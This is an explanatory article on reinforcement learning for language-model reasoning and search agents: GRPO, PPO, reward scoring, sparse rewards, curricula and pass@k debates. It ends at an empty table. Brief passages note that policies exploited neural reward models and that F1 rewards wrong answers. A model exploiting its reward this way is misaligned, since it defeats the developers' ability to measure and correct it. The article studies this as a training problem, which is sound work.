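# Reinforcement learning for reasoning and search in large language models: sparse rewards, training collapse and reward hacking

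## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason and search

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result, and making actions that scored well more likely. Developers first applied it to large language models mainly to align their answers with human preferences. More recently, they have used it to train models to work through long problems in mathematics and code, and to use a search engine as they work. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate worked examples, but reinforcement learning for these tasks needs only questions, a reference answer for each, and an automatic way to compare answers.

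The *policy* is the language model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer, including any tool calls. A *search agent* is a language model that issues search queries, reads the results and then answers. A *turn* is one stretch of the agent's own writing, up to a tool call or the final answer. An *outcome reward* scores only the final answer, and the *checker* is whatever computes that score.

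### One question from start to finish

A multi-hop question requires the agent to find one fact before it can look for another. For example, to answer "Which city and state does the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious come from?", the agent first has to find out who the singer is. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on such questions and showed how it handled this one.

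The model first reasoned that it needed to identify the singer, then wrote a query for information on the fragrance. The search engine returned an encyclopedia article that named Britney Spears. It next searched for her birthplace and got an article that gave McComb, Mississippi. The model then searched a third time, for the location of McComb, and correctly answered "McComb, Mississippi". A comparison model, trained by the same team using reinforcement learning without a search engine, named Beyoncé and answered Houston.

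Jin and colleagues interpret the third search as the model verifying its conclusion, but the reasoning just before it looks more like confusion. The model writes that Spears comes from McComb, Mississippi, and then that it needs to find out which city and state that is. Either way, the search added nothing to the answer, and the training had no way to detect this.

A prompt instructs the model to reason first, then to put any search query between two markers and its final answer between two others. When the model closes a query, the software pauses generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the top three passages into the text. The model then continues writing. If a turn contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a stock sentence about rethinking. The rollout ends with an answer or after four actions, which is enough for three searches and an answer. In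 this case, the search engine covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

### Scoring the answer

*Exact match* gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as twice the number of words the two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" and punctuation is ignored, some possible answers score as follows.

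| Answer | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | 1 | 1.00 |
| McComb | 0 | 0.67 |
| Jackson, Mississippi | 0 | 0.50 |
| Britney Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi | 0 | 0.44 |

Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* that exact match penalizes correct answers worded differently from the reference, and that F1 can give a high reward to wrong answers that share words with it. Under F1, the name of the wrong city can therefore score higher than a correct answer written as a full sentence.

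The choice of score affects what the model learns. When Song and colleagues trained the same model with each score as its reward, F1 led to an average of 60.6% over three test sets and exact match to only 39.7%, measured by whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the model's answer. Strictness alone may not explain the gap, because their exact-match reward was +1 or −1 while F1 ranged from 0 to 1, and nearly all of the gap came from two of the three test sets. Jin and colleagues trained a good search agent with an exact-match reward of 1 or 0.

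A newer option is to have another language model judge whether the answer is right. Wan and colleagues found that training with a cheap judge worked clearly better than training with F1. Their final test was also graded by a language model, from the same family as the training judge. Two checks suggest that the agent had not merely learned to give answers that this family of models would accept: a training judge from a different company worked about as well, and the team found strong agreement when it checked 100 of the test grader's verdicts by hand.

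Teams also differ on whether to reward correct formatting. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the F1 score with a reward of −1 if the output breaks the required format. Jin and colleagues used no format reward because their model already followed the structure, and Wan and colleagues concluded that such rewards are unnecessary.

### From a score to an update

Training uses the *policy gradient* to work out how to change the model's billions of parameters, because a score of 1 or 0 doesn't specify those changes by itself.

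The goal is to raise the expected reward, meaning the average reward over all the rollouts the model might produce, each weighted by its probability. A small change to the parameters leaves the reward of any particular rollout alone. It changes only how probable that rollout is. So the gradient of the expected reward is a sum over rollouts of the reward times the change in probability. Nobody can list every possible rollout, but a change in probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, and with that substitution the sum becomes an average over rollouts sampled from the model. Sampling is something a computer can do. The logarithm of a rollout's probability also splits into a sum over its tokens, which means that the update can work token by token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give the usual form:

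$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right]$$

For a language model, $s_t$ is the text so far, $a_t$ is the next token, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with parameters $\theta$. The *advantage* $\hat A_t$ is how much better the result was than a baseline. Training makes the token more likely in that context if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

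The advantage subtracts a baseline from the reward to reduce noise. Using the raw reward instead would give the same gradient on average, provided the baseline does not depend on the sampled token, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must still add up to one. Suppose a model already answers 90% of its questions correctly. With raw rewards, nearly every rollout pushes up the probability of its own tokens, and the useful information is in the small differences between these pushes. With a baseline of 0.9, a success counts for only +0.1 and a failure for −0.9.

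REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the plain version. It multiplies the gradient for every token by the reward of the whole rollout, sometimes after subtracting a simple baseline such as a running average of past rewards. It uses each batch of rollouts for only one update. That is wasteful when a rollout takes thousands of tokens and several searches, but Schulman and colleagues note that repeated updates on the same batch often wreck the policy by changing it too much.

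Their own algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes some reuse safe. It divides each token's probability under the updated model by its probability under the model that produced it, and stops rewarding changes once this *importance ratio* is too far from 1. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the algorithm averaged 0.82 with a limit of 20% and −0.39 with no limit. These tests used tiny networks to control simulated bodies, so the figures do not carry over to language models, but the method has also been used to train language models.

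PPO takes its baseline from a *value model*, a second network that reads an unfinished rollout and predicts the reward still to come. With the settings Jin and colleagues use, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the value model's prediction at that point. If the prediction for the fragrance question is 0.3 at the start and 0.9 once the article on Spears is in the text, the earliest tokens in a successful rollout get an advantage of +0.7 and the last ones +0.1. PPO can therefore treat different parts of the same rollout differently, if the predictions are reasonably accurate.

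The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it adds a great deal of memory and computation. It is also hard to train because the reward arrives only at the end. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, adds that a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote early on, which makes a partial solution a poor guide to the final reward.

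### Group Relative Policy Optimization

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. For each question the model produces a group of $G$ rollouts, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. The objective to maximise is

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]\Big)\right]$$

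with

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, $|o_i|$ is its length in tokens, $R_i$ is its reward, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that produced the rollouts.

Suppose the model tries the fragrance question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The advantages for a question always sum to zero. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. The standard deviation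 would also be zero, so some implementations, such as the one in *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on a tool-using mathematics agent, add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. In the successful attempt, the query that found Spears's birthplace gets +1.73, and so does the pointless third search. If a failed attempt also identified Spears with its first query but went wrong later, that query still gets −0.58. Within a rollout, only the effects of the clip and the penalty vary from token to token. Tokens in longer rollouts carry less weight because each rollout's contribution is divided by its length, $|o_i|$, so a token in a rollout of 2,000 tokens has a tenth of the weight of one in a rollout of 200. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, uses a variant that divides by the total number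 of tokens in the group instead, so that all tokens weigh the same.

Suppose the clip range $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the model wrote it. The objective stops rewarding increases above 0.12 if the rollout succeeded, and decreases below 0.08 if it failed. Each limit applies in only one direction because the formula takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms. If updates for other tokens have lowered the probability of a token in a successful rollout to 0.05, the unclipped term applies and the objective still fully rewards raising it.

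At the first update after sampling, the two models are identical, so the ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. It matters only when one batch of rollouts is used for several updates. *DeepSeekMath* describes a single update per batch. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 parts for successive updates, so the model had already changed by the time it was trained on the later parts. Data from a different distribution than the current model's is called *off-policy*. Researchers still disagree about how best to set the limit, and there are many variants.

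**The KL penalty.** KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL penalty and the clip both restrain the policy, but they compare it with different models. The clip uses the model that generated the current batch, while the KL penalty uses a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from the start of training. A policy that stays within the clip at every step can still drift far from its starting point over many steps.

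For a single token, the estimate in *DeepSeekMath* is $u-\log u-1$, where $u$ is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gives about 0.19. With the coefficient $\beta$ at 0.001, as in *DeepSeek-R1* and in the work of Jin and colleagues, the penalty is about 0.0002, which is very small compared with an advantage of 1.73. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, because a fixed reference holds the model back over thousands of steps. Some later recipes, including *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum*, drop the penalty to encourage exploration, but Song and colleagues, who set it to zero for one of their models, report occasional nonsensical output late in training.

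On the evidence so far, GRPO's group average works roughly as well as PPO's value model. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly as well after tuning. Jin and colleagues trained four models with each algorithm. GRPO did slightly better on three of them, but PPO did much better on the fourth, with an average exact match of 0.431 against GRPO's 0.350. GRPO also learned faster, but its reward collapsed in longer runs, while PPO's remained stable.

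The same team tried GRPO on that fourth model with groups of one, three and five rollouts, and the group of one did best, at 0.410. They describe this case as equivalent to REINFORCE. Taken literally, GRPO's formula gives a single rollout an advantage of zero, so the two are equivalent only if the software leaves out the group average when the group has one rollout. If it does, then REINFORCE, the oldest and simplest method, generalised better than GRPO with a group baseline, though it learned more slowly.

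### Why retrieved text stays out of the loss

A search agent's rollout contains both tokens that the model wrote and passages that the search engine returned. By default, the objective above would sum over both, so the training software *masks* the retrieved passages, leaving them out of the sum, the token count and the KL penalty.

The mask follows from the policy gradient, which measures how the probability of a rollout changes with the model's parameters. Once the model has written a query, the search engine's output depends only on that query and the collection it searches, so the output contributes nothing to the gradient. Without the mask, a successful rollout would train the model to write the retrieved encyclopedia text about Britney Spears, and a failed one would train it not to, neither of which would help it search well.

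In the main experiment of Jin and colleagues, the average exact match over seven test sets was 0.431 when retrieved text was masked and 0.343 when it was not. For a smaller model, the scores were 0.303 and 0.262. Song and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues also mask retrieved text.

The masked passages still affect training. They stay in the context, so the probability of every later token depends on them, and the advantage makes what the model wrote in response more or less likely. They also determine much of the reward, since a model that receives useless results will mostly answer wrongly. Jin and colleagues varied how many passages each search returned, and the average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They guess that one passage often lacks the needed fact, while five include so much irrelevant text that the model learns to rely less on what it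 retrieves.

### From mathematics to search

The method came from work on mathematics. In February 2024, DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a model with seven billion parameters and raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The checker was a reward model, a separate neural network that scored solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* followed in January 2025 and changed what people thought the approach could do. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO alone to a very large base model, without supervised fine-tuning. Fixed rules determined the reward by checking the format and the final answer, which was compared with a reference or, for code, run against test cases. The team did not use neural reward models for these reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition,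 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning grew longer and came to include checking and backtracking, which were not written into the reward. The released DeepSeek-R1 went through further training stages with supervised examples and preference rewards.

The paper makes a fairly modest claim about how much of this reinforcement learning created. It says the base model had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it could already produce plausible solutions for the training to select from. The policy gradient can only strengthen what the model sometimes writes, so a model that never produces a right answer learns nothing from an outcome reward.

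DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine, but within about three months several groups had extended its training method to search. Jin and colleagues reported an average score of 0.431 for their best 7B agent, against 0.304 for the ordinary method of retrieving once and then answering, and 0.276 for the same reinforcement learning without search. All three used the same underlying model, and the two with retrieval used the same search engine, which suggests that the gain comes from learning to search rather than from search or training alone. *ReSearch* (2025) describes parallel work with GRPO, also without any supervised reasoning steps.

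Song and colleagues found that rewarding the final answer was not always enough to make a model start searching. Their training began with a stage that rewarded the model for making at least one search, whether or not its answer was right. When they left this stage out for a model based on Llama, Meta's open model, it never used the search engine and answered from memory.

Zheng and colleagues moved training onto the live web. Each training step could trigger about 4,000 searches and page requests, so they needed a cluster of 50 servers, a cache of recent search results, and retries for websites that blocked them. They report gains of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on a fixed collection of documents, and call live training a fundamental requirement.

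### Where search agents stand in 2026

It is still unsettled whether training on the live web produces better search agents than training on a fixed collection. Wan and colleagues compared published 7B agents on ten benchmarks in February 2026, and those trained on the live web did better. DeepResearcher averaged 56.6%, compared with 50.9% for Search-R1, which trained on a fixed collection. But the agents also differ in their data, tools and length of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the live web. *LiteResearcher* (2026) argues that the noise and instability of the real web are the main obstacle to training at scale, and proposes a simulated web that copies its structure. The agents in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) train on a closed collection, but some of their tests use the open web. A fixed collection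 is cheaper and easier to reproduce, and the evidence that it produces worse agents comes from comparisons in which too many other things vary.

The basic training method has changed less than the number of new papers might suggest. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of work up to September 2025, found that most teams train a single model with search, browsing and code tools, often after a small supervised warm-up to teach it the tool format. The October 2026 agents are still rewarded for answers that exactly match the reference answer, with a bonus of 0.1 for a well-formed answer.

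Wan and colleagues changed the baseline by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each rollout with the average of the *others* in its group. Rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 then give advantages of +1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. RLOO needed fewer samples than GRPO, which the team attributes to its fresh, on-policy data rather than to the different advantage calculation. The switch to RLOO, together with the model judge, better-filtered questions and more tolerance for errors at test time, raised their agent's average score from 61.4% to 71.1%.

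These averages combine very different scores. That agent gets over 90% on several of the older question sets but 6.2% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of short questions whose answers take persistent browsing to find. *CAFE* (2026) also reports low scores on BrowseComp-Plus, which replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents. A 7B model's exact-match score rose from 4.4% to 5.3% after supervised fine-tuning, then to 6.8% after GRPO. These are small models, so their scores are weak evidence of what the largest commercial agents can do. OpenAI has acknowledged using reinforcement learning for its Deep Research agent but, as Zheng and colleagues complained in 2025, has not published the method.

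Higher scores would not settle whether a reward for right answers also teaches a model to search well. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) points out that most of this work assumes it does, and that few studies had tested the assumption.

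## When a sparse reward gives nothing to learn from

A reward is *sparse* if very few rollouts earn it, and a model that never earns it learns nothing from it. Sparsity depends on the model as well as the task. A reward for fixing a software bug may be sparse for a small model but not for a large one, and it becomes less sparse as training improves the model.

Other faults in a reward can look like sparsity. A *delayed* reward arrives only at the end of a rollout. Every outcome reward is delayed, but it isn't sparse for a model that gets half its answers right. A *noisy* reward varies by chance, as when a judge model accepts an answer one time and rejects it the next. A *wrong* reward consistently gives credit for something other than the task, as F1 does when it gives half marks for naming the wrong city. More sampling helps with a sparse reward and averages out a noisy one, but more training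 on a wrong reward makes the problem worse. Researchers also use "sparse" loosely for any reward that comes once per rollout. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for search agents.

### How often a group carries a signal

Under GRPO, a question teaches the model something only if its group of rollouts contains both successes and failures. Suppose each of the $G$ rollouts succeeds independently with probability $p$. All of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

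$$P(\text{mixed group})=1-p^G-(1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |

The formula is symmetric, so a question the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. Larger groups help, but at a success rate of 1%, eight times as many rollouts produce only about six times as many mixed groups. Scoring failures as −1 instead of 0 makes no difference, because GRPO subtracts the group's average. PPO has the same problem, because its value model soon learns to predict failure on a question the policy never solves, and the advantage is then close to zero.

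The share of groups with nothing to learn from varies a lot between studies. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found no successes in 18% of groups of eight. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026) reports a much worse result for a one-billion-parameter model training on short Python exercises, where 83% of rollouts scored zero and 74% of groups gave no signal. If every exercise had the same 17% chance of success, groups of four would lack a signal only 48% of the time, and larger groups less often. The successes were probably concentrated on exercises that the model nearly always solved. An average success rate can therefore make a training set look more useful than it is.

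A mixed group with a single success still gives a poor learning signal. In a group of eight, that success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) calculates how noisy the resulting update is. The part that comes from successes is an average over the successful rollouts, so its variance is inversely proportional to their number, and with only one success there is no averaging to reduce it.

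### Why long tasks are worse

If a task takes ten steps, all of which must go right, and each succeeds 80% of the time, the model completes the task about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$). With twenty steps it succeeds about 1% of the time, and the share of groups of eight attempts that contain both successes and failures falls from 60% to 9%. Real agents do somewhat better because they can repeat a failed search. Improvements at each step also compound, so raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% lifts success on the twenty-step task from 1% to 12%.

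*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a stable run in which a model with 14 billion parameters had not learned to fix any new bugs by step 146. The model trained on about 280 tasks from SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real bugs in software repositories, and each attempt took about ten turns of shell commands. At step 146, only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The average reward was about 0.20 at step 16 and 0.18 at the end. Since so few rollouts passed a test, most of that reward must have come from something else. The average reward can therefore be well above zero even when the reward for passing tests is sparse.

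Information theory gives another way to see the difficulty. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only if success and failure are equally likely. In general it carries

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average, which is 0.47 at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 at 1%. A group of eight rollouts at 1% therefore yields about 0.65 bits, although the model may have written tens of thousands of tokens to get them. Most of the information is in the rare successes: one success carries 6.6 bits, while a failure carries about 0.015. A worked solution, by contrast, gives supervised fine-tuning a target for every token.

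### Choosing what to train on

One remedy is to discard the uninformative groups and sample more. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this *dynamic sampling* in *DAPO*, a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They generate 16 answers to each question, drop the question if all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, and keep drawing questions until the batch is full. They were mainly concerned about questions that had become too easy. As training goes on, the model answers more questions perfectly, so fewer contribute to each update and the gradient becomes smaller and noisier.

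Adding dynamic sampling to a 32-billion-parameter model's training raised its score on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%. It was the last of several changes, so its effect on its own might be larger or smaller than these eight points. Dynamic sampling needs extra rollouts, but total training time hardly changed, because the slowest rollouts in each batch determined how long the batch took anyway and the model needed fewer updates. This may not hold for search agents, which also have to run the searches in every discarded rollout.

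Dynamic sampling does little for the hardest questions. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 rollouts fail 85% of the time, and dynamic sampling drops the question. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training toward questions of medium difficulty, and gives hard questions more rollouts instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard questions.

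*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that dynamic sampling used more computation without improving accuracy. The paper's explanation is that the filter may remove the correct answers to a question and leave only the bad ones. Yu and colleagues' filter keeps or drops all the answers to a question together, so it can't do this. The negative result may therefore come from a different implementation.

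*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) trains a 4B search agent on the live web. Instead of drawing extra samples, it multiplies the advantages in mixed groups by the total number of groups divided by the number of mixed ones. If only a quarter of the groups are mixed, the multiplier is four. This restores the size of the update, but it adds no information and magnifies the noise along with the signal.

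A *curriculum* instead orders the tasks by difficulty, so that the model gets hard ones when it has some chance of solving them. This could work because an agent that becomes more reliable at each step on ten-step tasks will start to succeed on twenty-step tasks too, if the steps are similar. Singh and colleagues use a simple version, which removes questions once the agent solves them at least 90% of the time. *CuSearch* (2026) applies the idea to rollouts, training preferentially on those with more searches and raising the target depth as deep rollouts become more common. It did better than plain GRPO in nearly all the paper's comparisons.

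Building a curriculum requires estimating how hard each problem is, which can take a lot of computation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sort problems by how many attempts the model needs before its first correct answer. Their bands run from "Easy", where the first attempt succeeds, to "Beyond", where 256 attempts all fail. They repeat the measurement with three random seeds, so a single hard problem can take 768 attempts. They also have to measure again in each of three rounds, because difficulty changes as the model improves. A curriculum can't consist only of the hardest problems, because nearly every group of attempts would then fail.

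### Giving the model some help

If the model never succeeds, no way of selecting questions will produce a signal, so the information has to come from elsewhere. A *supervised warm start* trains the model on worked examples before reinforcement learning. In each round, Cai and colleagues take just ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it can't solve, have a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tune on those before returning to GRPO.

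The drawback of a warm start is that its examples shape much of the later training. Singh and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning amplifies whatever search habits the model picked up in the warm start, leaving developers little control over how the agent explores and checks its sources, so they skip this step. Cai and colleagues add that training on a large set of a teacher's solutions makes the result depend on the teacher and can cause the model to forget earlier skills.

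Hints reveal less of the solution. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) puts the beginning of a correct solution into the prompt and has the model finish it. The model succeeds more often when this prefix is longer, so the training software can adjust the length until about half the rollouts succeed, which is the rate at which the reward carries the most information. The software later withdraws the hints because the model won't have them when it is in use. This method needs a written solution for every hard problem.

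For search agents, Xiong and colleagues insert advice during the rollout. A message tells the agent to stop searching if recent searches have turned up little of use, or to search once more if they have been useful but the model still gives the reference answer a low probability. These messages become rarer during training and finally disappear. With a 3B model, the full method scored an average exact match of 0.411, and leaving out these messages reduced it to 0.380. The paper also reports 0.303 with no guidance at all, but that figure doesn't appear to come from a matched run. Of the seven scores it averages, five are identical to those the paper lists for one published Search-R1 model, and two are identical to those for another.

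### Reusing successes and grading failures

Since a rare success carries so much information, it makes sense to reuse it. Singh and colleagues store the agent's most recent successful rollout for each question. If every new rollout for that question fails, they replace one of them with the stored success, so the group contains both successes and failures. This can't help with a question the agent has never solved.

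They tested replay together with pruning and rescaling, so replay's own contribution is unknown. The combination scored higher than GRPO on all four test sets, with gains ranging from 0.3 points on SimpleQA to 5.4 on Seal0. Average length was 5,000 tokens, compared with 9,000 for GRPO, because the GRPO agent had started to repeat its searches. When training continued on harder questions with the same reward, the new agent's rollouts stopped growing before they reached 6,000 tokens and its scores rose only a little. The team blames replay for this, because they think replaying old successes ties the agent to short, predictable rollouts. The stored rollouts are also off-policy, since an earlier version of the model produced them.

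A group of failures can also be informative if some failures score lower than others. *RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4B model to plan chemical syntheses. The model works backwards from a target molecule, choosing reactions until every ingredient is something a chemist can buy. A complete route scores up to 1.0, with small deductions for malformed tool calls, too many predictions and too many steps. An incomplete route scores −1.0, and a rollout with no valid tool calls scores −1.5.

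Suppose that all eight rollouts for a molecule fail, and one of them never makes a valid tool call. The mean reward is −1.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.165, so the malformed rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38. The model learns to call its tools correctly but learns nothing about chemistry, because a route one reaction short of completion scores the same as a hopeless one. Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how small a difference was. Deducting 0.02 from one of eight successful routes would produce the same −2.65. Graded penalties for minor faults can therefore influence training as much as the main task does. Rewarding useful intermediate steps would give the model more information about the search itself, but someone has to decide which steps are useful.

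RetroAgent solved 4% of 190 difficult molecules on the first try before training and 53% afterwards. It is unclear how much the graded penalties contributed, because it still solved 51% without the deduction for long routes, and the paper doesn't test the −1.5 penalty separately. The reward may not have been very sparse to begin with. If every molecule had a 4.4% success rate, about 30% of groups of eight attempts would already contain a success.

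### Does training create new solutions?

If a model has to stumble on a solution before training can strengthen it, perhaps training only makes existing solutions more likely. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mostly in terms of a measure called *pass@k*. It is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is meant to show what the model can do at all. To estimate it for one problem, researchers usually draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

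$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k},$$

the probability that a random choice of $k$ of those samples includes a correct one.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. If a model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training then makes it solve 60 of the problems every time and the other 40 never, pass@1 rises to 60% and pass@256 falls to 60%.

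In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with their base models in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each ($k=1$), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, $k$, rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model was about nine points ahead at $k=128$. The team concluded that current training helps a model find solutions it could already reach more efficiently, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, improved results at every $k$.

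Some of the correct answers among 256 attempts at a mathematics problem could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 problems from a grade-school set, the base model had produced at least one valid argument. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, where a program has to pass all its tests. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already typical of the base model is weaker, since it comes from two competition problems.

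*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, which Cai and colleagues summarise as longer and carefully controlled training can expand the set of problems a model solves. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests this happens because training perfects simple sub-tasks, which makes long combinations of them possible.

A model that gets each step of a twenty-step task right half the time will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but a test with 256 or 1,024 samples would probably miss the complete solution. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined, so the two sides can disagree even when they accept the same results. A language model gives almost any text some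 tiny probability, so saying that the base model can't do a task always means that it can't do it within a given number of attempts.

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues reported that their curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 points on average across five models, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The models trained with the curriculum solved 226 of the 538 problems that the original models had failed in 256 attempts, but failed 38 that the originals had solved. The method includes a teacher's worked solutions, which Yue and colleagues had already found to expand the range of problems a model can solve, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning creates new solutions.

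Results for plain reinforcement learning also varied widely around the average. For Qwen3-8B, pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12% to 37%, while for a Llama model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it fell from 74% to 55%. The Qwen3 gain is hard to interpret because the starting model scored so low. Cai and colleagues give its ordinary accuracy on MATH500 as 20%, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 76% for the base version of the same model. Training may have partly fixed a problem with answer format or length.

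Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 experiment provides the most detailed evidence so far. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and compared it with its base model on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that runs both models at once. At the roughly 4% of positions where the models' preferred next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's choice. Everywhere else, it samples from the base model.

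| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

The trained model's lead over the base model disappears by 256 attempts, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid keeps nearly all of the gain at one attempt and solves more problems than the trained model at 256. That lead over the trained model is statistically significant, while the hybrid's lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. A mixture that picked one of the two models for each whole answer did no better than the trained model, at 61.5%. So training improved some of the model's choices and also made its answers less varied, and the two effects can be at least partly separated.

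Those choices can affect accuracy. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain in accuracy, but forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy by more than half. Zhang and colleagues note that their results don't prove that training created solutions the base model lacked, and that no finite number of samples could settle the question.

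On this evidence, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the loss of variety that often accompanies this is avoidable. The case for new abilities looks stronger for agents on long tasks. Yue and colleagues suggested that interaction over many turns might extend what models can do. RetroAgent's untrained model solved about 17% of the molecules over repeated attempts, whether its budget was 100 or 500 predicted reaction lists. After training, it solved 71% with the smaller budget and 85% with the larger. The budget counts reaction lists rather than attempts, so this isn't a pass@k test. But the untrained model had stopped gaining from a larger budget, and its searches rarely went more than 15 reactions deep.

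## Deciding which step deserves the reward

*Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the final result. It can go wrong even when many rollouts in a group succeed and rewards are not sparse, because GRPO penalizes a failed rollout's good queries along with its bad ones.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the fragrance question, each with three turns: two searches and an answer.

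| Rollout | First search | Second search | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
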